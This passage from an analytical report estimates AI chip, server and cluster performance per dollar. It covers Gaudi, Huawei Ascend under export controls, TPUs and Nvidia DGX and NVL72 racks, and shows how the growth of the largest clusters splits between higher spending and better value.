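Jon Peddie Research, which studies the graphics market, reports that Intel compared whole boards, putting its Gaudi 3 kit at two-thirds of the cost of comparable platforms and its Gaudi 2 kit at one-third. Given the kits' prices, both fractions imply that a rival board cost about $190,000, close to SemiAnalysis' 2023 estimate of $195,000 for the GPUs in an H100 server.

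Between the two generations, FP8 speed doubled but the price rose 92%, so FP8 speed per dollar improved by 4%. Speed per dollar improved substantially only for 16-bit arithmetic.

Gaudi's low price did not lead to large sales. Intel said in October 2024 that it would miss its target of $500 million in Gaudi revenue for the year. Even meeting that target would have required selling only about 32,000 Gaudi 3s at list price.

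### Huawei and the Chinese market

US export controls limit which chips Nvidia may sell in China, so Huawei's Ascend chips compete there with slower Nvidia products than they would elsewhere. The table shows both. Epoch AI estimated the Nvidia price ranges. The Huawei prices come from Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), converted at the article's rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. If a Huawei chip has two prices, the first is from the start of 2026 and the second from September.

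| Chip | Available in China | Price | 16-bit, TFLOP/s | GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | About $10,000 | 312 | 31 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | 989 | 28–40 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | $10,000–15,000 | About 150 | 10–15 |
| Ascend 910C | From early 2025 | $13,400, then $16,400 | 780 | 58, then 48 |
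| Ascend 950PR | From early 2026 | $8,900, then $11,900 | About 500 | 56, then 42 |
| Ascend 950DT | From late 2026 | Over $37,000 | About 500 | Under 14 |

The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. The H20's speed is calculated from its performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series. The 910C's speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The figures for the 950 chips use an assumed 16-bit speed of half their FP8 speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s.

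After a change in the law, the H20 replaced the H800 as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, and the 16-bit speed per dollar available to Chinese buyers fell by almost two-thirds. If speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that drop equals about 3.6 years of progress.

Huawei's main alternative to the H20 in 2024 was the 910B, which it said rivaled the A100. The 910C combines two 910B chips and reaches about 800 TFLOP/s, according to the market research firm TrendForce, so a single 910B reaches about 400. The 910B would have matched or beaten the H20's speed per dollar at any price up to about $32,500. Yet Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in 2024, for about $12 billion. Chinese buyers evidently valued the H20's memory and Nvidia's software more than peak speed, or could not get enough of Huawei's chips.

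At its early 2026 price, the 910C offered about 1.5 times as much rated computing power per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price outside China. Epoch AI expects the advantage to be smaller in practice because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

The 950PR does not improve performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei gave it two dies of about 400 square millimeters each instead of the 910C's two of about 665, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Performance per dollar improves only in shorter number formats, reaching 84 GFLOP/s per dollar in FP8 at the September price.

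The 950DT uses the same compute die as the 950PR but costs more than three times as much, largely because it has faster memory. Before Reuters reported the 950DT's price as $37,000, Epoch AI had assumed it was $20,000. At the assumed price, Epoch AI found that the B300 gave 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 gives more than six times as much FP4 speed per dollar and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

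#### Two separate markets

Export controls also raise Huawei's costs. Since December 2024, the United States has restricted exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China. Chinese chipmakers buy some on the grey market, typically at several times the price that others pay, according to Reuters' sources. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fits about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area. From January to September 2026, the price of the 910C rose 22% and that of the 950PR rose 33%, which offsets 9 and 12 months of progress, respectively.

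Combining sales in China with sales elsewhere can distort a global trend. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for about a tenth of the spending in Epoch AI's sales-based series. Without it, average performance per dollar that quarter would have been 9% higher. When H20 exports stopped, the global average rose even though buyers outside China had no better choice of chips than before.

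Huawei may weaken this separation. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that customers outside China have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since November 30.

### Growth compared with GPUs

Only the TPUs have prices for enough generations to estimate a growth rate. Google's 16-bit speed per dollar rose 2.4-fold between the v4's preview for cloud customers in May 2022 and the v7's release in November 2025. In constant dollars, it rose 2.6-fold, doubling every 2.5 years. Nvidia's doubled every 2.8 years from the A100 to the B200 and every 2.4 years from the V100 to the B200.

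The TPU figure is rough. It could be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.5 years given the price ranges for the v4 and v7, and it would be 1.5 years if the comparison ended with the v6e instead of the v7. But the central estimate doesn't suggest that TPUs improve faster per dollar than GPUs.

It is much clearer that these chips start at a lower price. If Nvidia took the same 58% margin on the B200 that Broadcom appears to take on the v7, the B200 would sell for about $15,000, and the v7's threefold lead in speed per dollar would shrink to 1.3-fold. Because both chips' production costs are uncertain, that remaining lead could be anywhere from 6% to 63%. A company that switches from GPUs to its own chips can gain several years of progress at once, but the evidence does not show that its chips then improve faster than GPUs.

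## What the trend looks like for whole servers and clusters

The 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's own servers and racks has doubled about every two years since 2016, close to the rate for the chips inside them. The largest AI clusters have grown much faster, by 2.5 times a year, but about 70% of that growth came from higher spending.

Large buyers pay for servers, networks and buildings as well as chips. If chips make up a share s of the total cost, then

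cluster FLOP/s per dollar = chip FLOP/s per dollar × s

When s, the chip's share of the total cost, is one-half, a buyer gets half as much speed per dollar as the chip's price suggests. The doubling time is still the same as the chip's as long as s stays constant. The chip trend overstates progress for buyers of whole servers and clusters if s falls and understates it if s rises.

### Nvidia's servers and racks

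Nvidia announced prices for its early DGX servers even when it published none for the chips. The first DGX-1, with eight P100s, cost $129,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia's supercomputer-in-a-box needs 3.2kW of juice* (2016). The version with eight V100s cost $149,000, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's first Volta-powered GPU sits in a $149k supercomputer* (2017). The DGX-2 had 16 V100s and cost $399,000, according to TOP500's *NVIDIA Brings HPC and AI Under Single Platform with HGX-2* (2018).

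Later prices are less reliable. For the DGX H100, *What Is the Price of an NVIDIA DGX H100 System?* (2025), a guide from the hosting company Go4hosting, gives a wide price range from early 2025, more than two years after the chip's launch. For the DGX B200, Wccftech's *NVIDIA “Blackwell” DGX B200 Listed* reports one reseller's price.

Nvidia has never confirmed prices for its NVL72 racks, which each link 72 GPUs into one system. The ranges below for the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks come from an unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The same source put the GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, but the investor newsletter Data Gravity reviewed purchase orders at just under $5 million for *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). The table uses the lower price because buyers paid it, although their orders were small.

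| System | On sale | Price | Price per GPU | 16-bit, TFLOP/s | GFLOP/s per 2024 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 with P100 | 2016 | $129,000 | $16,100 | 170 | 1.0 |
| DGX-1 with V100 | 2017 | $149,000 | $18,600 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| DGX-2 | 2018 | $399,000 | $24,900 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| DGX A100 | 2020 | $199,000 | $24,900 | 2,500 | 10 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | $300,000–500,000 | $37,500–62,500 | 7,900 | 16–27 |
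| DGX B200 | Late 2024 | $515,000 | $64,400 | 18,000 | 35 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Late 2024 | $2.8–3.4 million | $39,000–47,000 | 180,000 | 53–64 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Mid-2025 | About $5 million | $69,000 | 180,000 | 38 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | $5–7 million | $69,000–97,000 | About 290,000 | 44–61 |

The speeds are for dense operations. The DGX B200's speed is a quarter of the 72,000 TFLOP/s that Nvidia advertises, because Nvidia's figure is for FP8 with sparsity. The last column assumes 3% annual inflation since 2024 and treats the GB200 rack's price as 2024 dollars.

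A least-squares line through the midpoints for all nine systems gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. Leaving out the first system, which had no tensor cores, lengthens it to 2.4 years. The next table compares the systems with the chip series, using only the first and last product of each.

| Comparison | Starting from the P100 | Starting from the V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, to the B200 | 29-fold, doubling every 1.7 years | 7.4-fold, doubling every 2.4 years |
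| DGX-1 to DGX B200 | 35-fold, doubling every 1.7 years | 6.7-fold, doubling every 2.6 years |
| DGX-1 to GB200 NVL72 | 58-fold, doubling every 1.5 years | 11-fold, doubling every 2.0 years |

The differences between chips and DGX servers are smaller than the uncertainty in the prices. For example, the chip series uses the price of the plug-in P100 card, but the DGX-1 used the P100 module. At Microway's price for the module, the chip's gain would be about 38-fold instead of 29-fold.

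#### What a system price includes

FLOP/s per dollar fell by about a quarter from the DGX-1 with V100s to the DGX-2, although both used the same GPU. Two DGX-1s had the same peak speed as one DGX-2 and cost $101,000 less. Part of the extra money paid for the 12 switch chips that, according to Nvidia's specifications, connected all 16 GPUs. The switches made the DGX-2 more useful for large models, but peak speed does not measure that benefit.

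The first DGX-1 was not clearly a bargain either. The Next Platform estimated in 2016 that a server with eight K80s cost $60,000 to $70,000, without software or support. That server offered about 1.6 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as the DGX-1. The DGX-1 was better value only for work that could use FP16, where it offered about 23% more speed per dollar.

DGX prices also overstate what large buyers pay. In 2025 Patel and Nishball put the price of an H100 server at around $190,000, well below the low end of the DGX H100 range. TOP500 similarly expected server makers to sell servers for less than the DGX-2 by using Nvidia's HGX-2 design, which had the same GPUs and switches.

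The GB200 rack appears to offer 1.7 times as much speed per dollar as the DGX B200, even though their GPUs are nearly the same. This may be because the prices come from different kinds of sellers. The DGX figure is one reseller's listing, while many rack quotes are manufacturers' prices without a proper warranty, according to Tom's Hardware's source. Nvidia's marketing piece *Give me a report on the revenue-per-rack economics of AI inference* (2026) treats a GB200 NVL72 as a $5 million investment. At that price, the rack would provide 36 GFLOP/s per dollar, about the same as the DGX B200.

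The GB300 rack costs about 60% more than the GB200 rack but has the same 16-bit speed, so its 16-bit speed per dollar is a third lower after inflation. Its FP4 speed is 50% higher, which roughly cancels the price increase after inflation. Some of the price difference may come from comparing quotes with small orders placed during the 2026 memory shortage. Vera Rubin's 16-bit speed per dollar is roughly the same as the GB200's. About $1 million of its price is for storage, and excluding that would raise its speed per dollar by a fifth.

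### How the cost divides

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI chips account for just under half of a training cluster's hardware cost. The study covered 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. On average, chips made up 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server (including the seller's markup) 29%, networking between servers 17%, and energy 9%.

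These shares follow largely from two assumptions. The first is that a server costs 1.64 times as much as its GPUs. Cottier and colleagues calculated this factor by comparing the prices of DGX servers with those of single GPUs, which gave 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. The second is that networking between servers makes up 19% of a cluster's hardware cost, an estimate based on Nvidia's design for H100 clusters. An expert told them the share was 10% to 20% for A100 clusters.

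The two assumptions turn each dollar spent on chips into about two dollars of hardware:

- $1.00 of chips becomes $1.64 of servers.
- Servers are 81% of the cluster's cost, so the whole cluster costs $1.64 / 0.81 = $2.02.
- Chips are therefore 49% of the hardware cost, other server parts 32% and networking 19%.

Adding energy at 9% of the total reduces these shares to about 45%, 29% and 17%, almost exactly what the study reports. The study cannot show whether the chips' share has changed, because it applied the same networking share to every model and derived the server factor from only three chips. The server factor is also uncertain. The A100's factor of 1.66 is based on a chip price of $15,000, but at The Next Platform's estimate of $10,000, it would be 2.5.

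Newer estimates suggest that chips now make up a somewhat larger share of a server's price. SemiAnalysis' 2023 figures for the H100 are $24,000 for the GPU and $34,000 per GPU for the whole server, so the server costs 1.4 times as much as its GPUs. In the GB300 racks that Data Gravity studied, the GPU modules cost about $3.4 million of the $5 million total, a factor of 1.5. The GPUs are therefore 68% of the rack's price, compared with 61% under the older factor of 1.64. This change would have raised speed per dollar by about 11% more for servers than for chips, a small effect over several years.

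The purchase price of a rack also leaves out the data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings, land, cooling and electrical equipment. A GB300 rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, so its share of the $14 billion is about $1.9 million. In 2026 dollars, its 180,000 TFLOP/s therefore works out as follows:

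| Cost included | Total | 16-bit, GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPU modules | $3.4 million | 53 |
| Complete rack | $5.0 million | 36 |
| Rack and its share of the data center | $6.9 million | 26 |

Even the last row omits storage and the main network switches, so a company building a new data center gets less than half the speed per dollar calculated from GPU prices alone.

Running costs also affect how much an upgrade is worth. In July 2026, each GPU in a GB200 rack cost a very large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.17 for an H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed at 1.6 times the cost, so it gives 59% more peak speed per dollar. The GB300 costs $2.31 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, and gives only 28% more than the H100. The racks'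 advantage is much larger in some real workloads, partly because of their fast links.

According to *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), the previous generation change, from the A100 to the H100, brought a poor gain in performance per dollar of total ownership cost because the price rose so much.

### Growth of the largest clusters

The best evidence on clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suitable for training AI models and be at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

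The growth rates are based on the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5-fold | 2.4–2.7 |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | 1.9-fold | 1.8–2.1 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |

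Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives the growth in speed per dollar:

2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32

Speed per dollar therefore rose 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Rounding in the growth rates alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.0 years. Combining opposite ends of the two confidence intervals widens the range to between 1.7 and 5.2 years.

This result is not an independent check on the chip trend. When owners had not reported a system's cost, which was true of most systems, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from chip prices:

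cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first two factors are Cottier and colleagues' allowances for the rest of the server and for networking, and the last is a 15% bulk discount. Because all three are constant, the modeled systems' speed per dollar can rise only when owners use chips with better speed per dollar or when chip prices change. Pilz and colleagues think 90% of their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true cost.

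Comparing individual systems gives a much slower rate, with speed per dollar rising only 1.6-fold in about six years. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, had a 16-bit speed of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or 17 GFLOP/s per dollar. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 200,000 H100s and H200s, led in March 2025 with 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s for an estimated $7 billion, or 28 GFLOP/s per dollar.

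Government discounts probably explain much of the difference. Pilz and colleagues cite reporting that implies Summit's owner paid close to half price for its GPUs. A private buyer in 2019 would have got fewer GFLOP/s per dollar, so the gain by 2025 would have been larger.

Counting the cost of data center buildings probably does not slow the trend much. The leading systems' speed per watt, including power for cooling, rose 34% a year. If the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity stayed constant in real terms, speed per dollar of building costs would also have risen 34% a year, about as fast as speed per dollar of hardware.

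### More spending or more speed per dollar

Logarithms divide the growth in cluster speed between higher spending and better value, because they turn the product of two growth factors into a sum:

ln 2.5 = ln 1.9 + ln 1.32

0.92 ≈ 0.64 + 0.27

Spending accounts for 0.64 of the 0.92, or 70%, and speed per dollar for the other 30%. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, spending's share could be anywhere from 59% to 85%.

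Over six years, these rates would make the leading clusters about 240 times as fast, because spending would rise 47-fold and speed per dollar about fivefold.

Counting chips instead of dollars makes technical progress look more important. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so faster chips appear to account for half of the growth. But hardware cost per chip also rose 19% a year (1.9 / 1.6 = 1.19), so much of the extra speed per chip came from buying more expensive hardware.

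The 16-bit speed of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. If speed per dollar improved by 32% a year for both groups, spending per system roughly doubled each year for companies and rose by about 44% a year for governments and universities.

Lower precision and longer training runs helped the computing used to train AI models grow even faster. When Pilz and colleagues measured each chip in its fastest format from 32 to 8 bits, the computing power of companies' leading systems grew 3.0-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. The largest training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2-fold annual growth, which matches an earlier estimate for the computing used to train the largest models.

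Cluster growth has since accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If speed per dollar kept rising 32% a year, spending on the largest site grew about 2.5-fold a year and accounted for 77% of the growth in capacity. If speed per dollar rose 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's sales-based series, spending accounted for about two-thirds. Epoch AI also found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.
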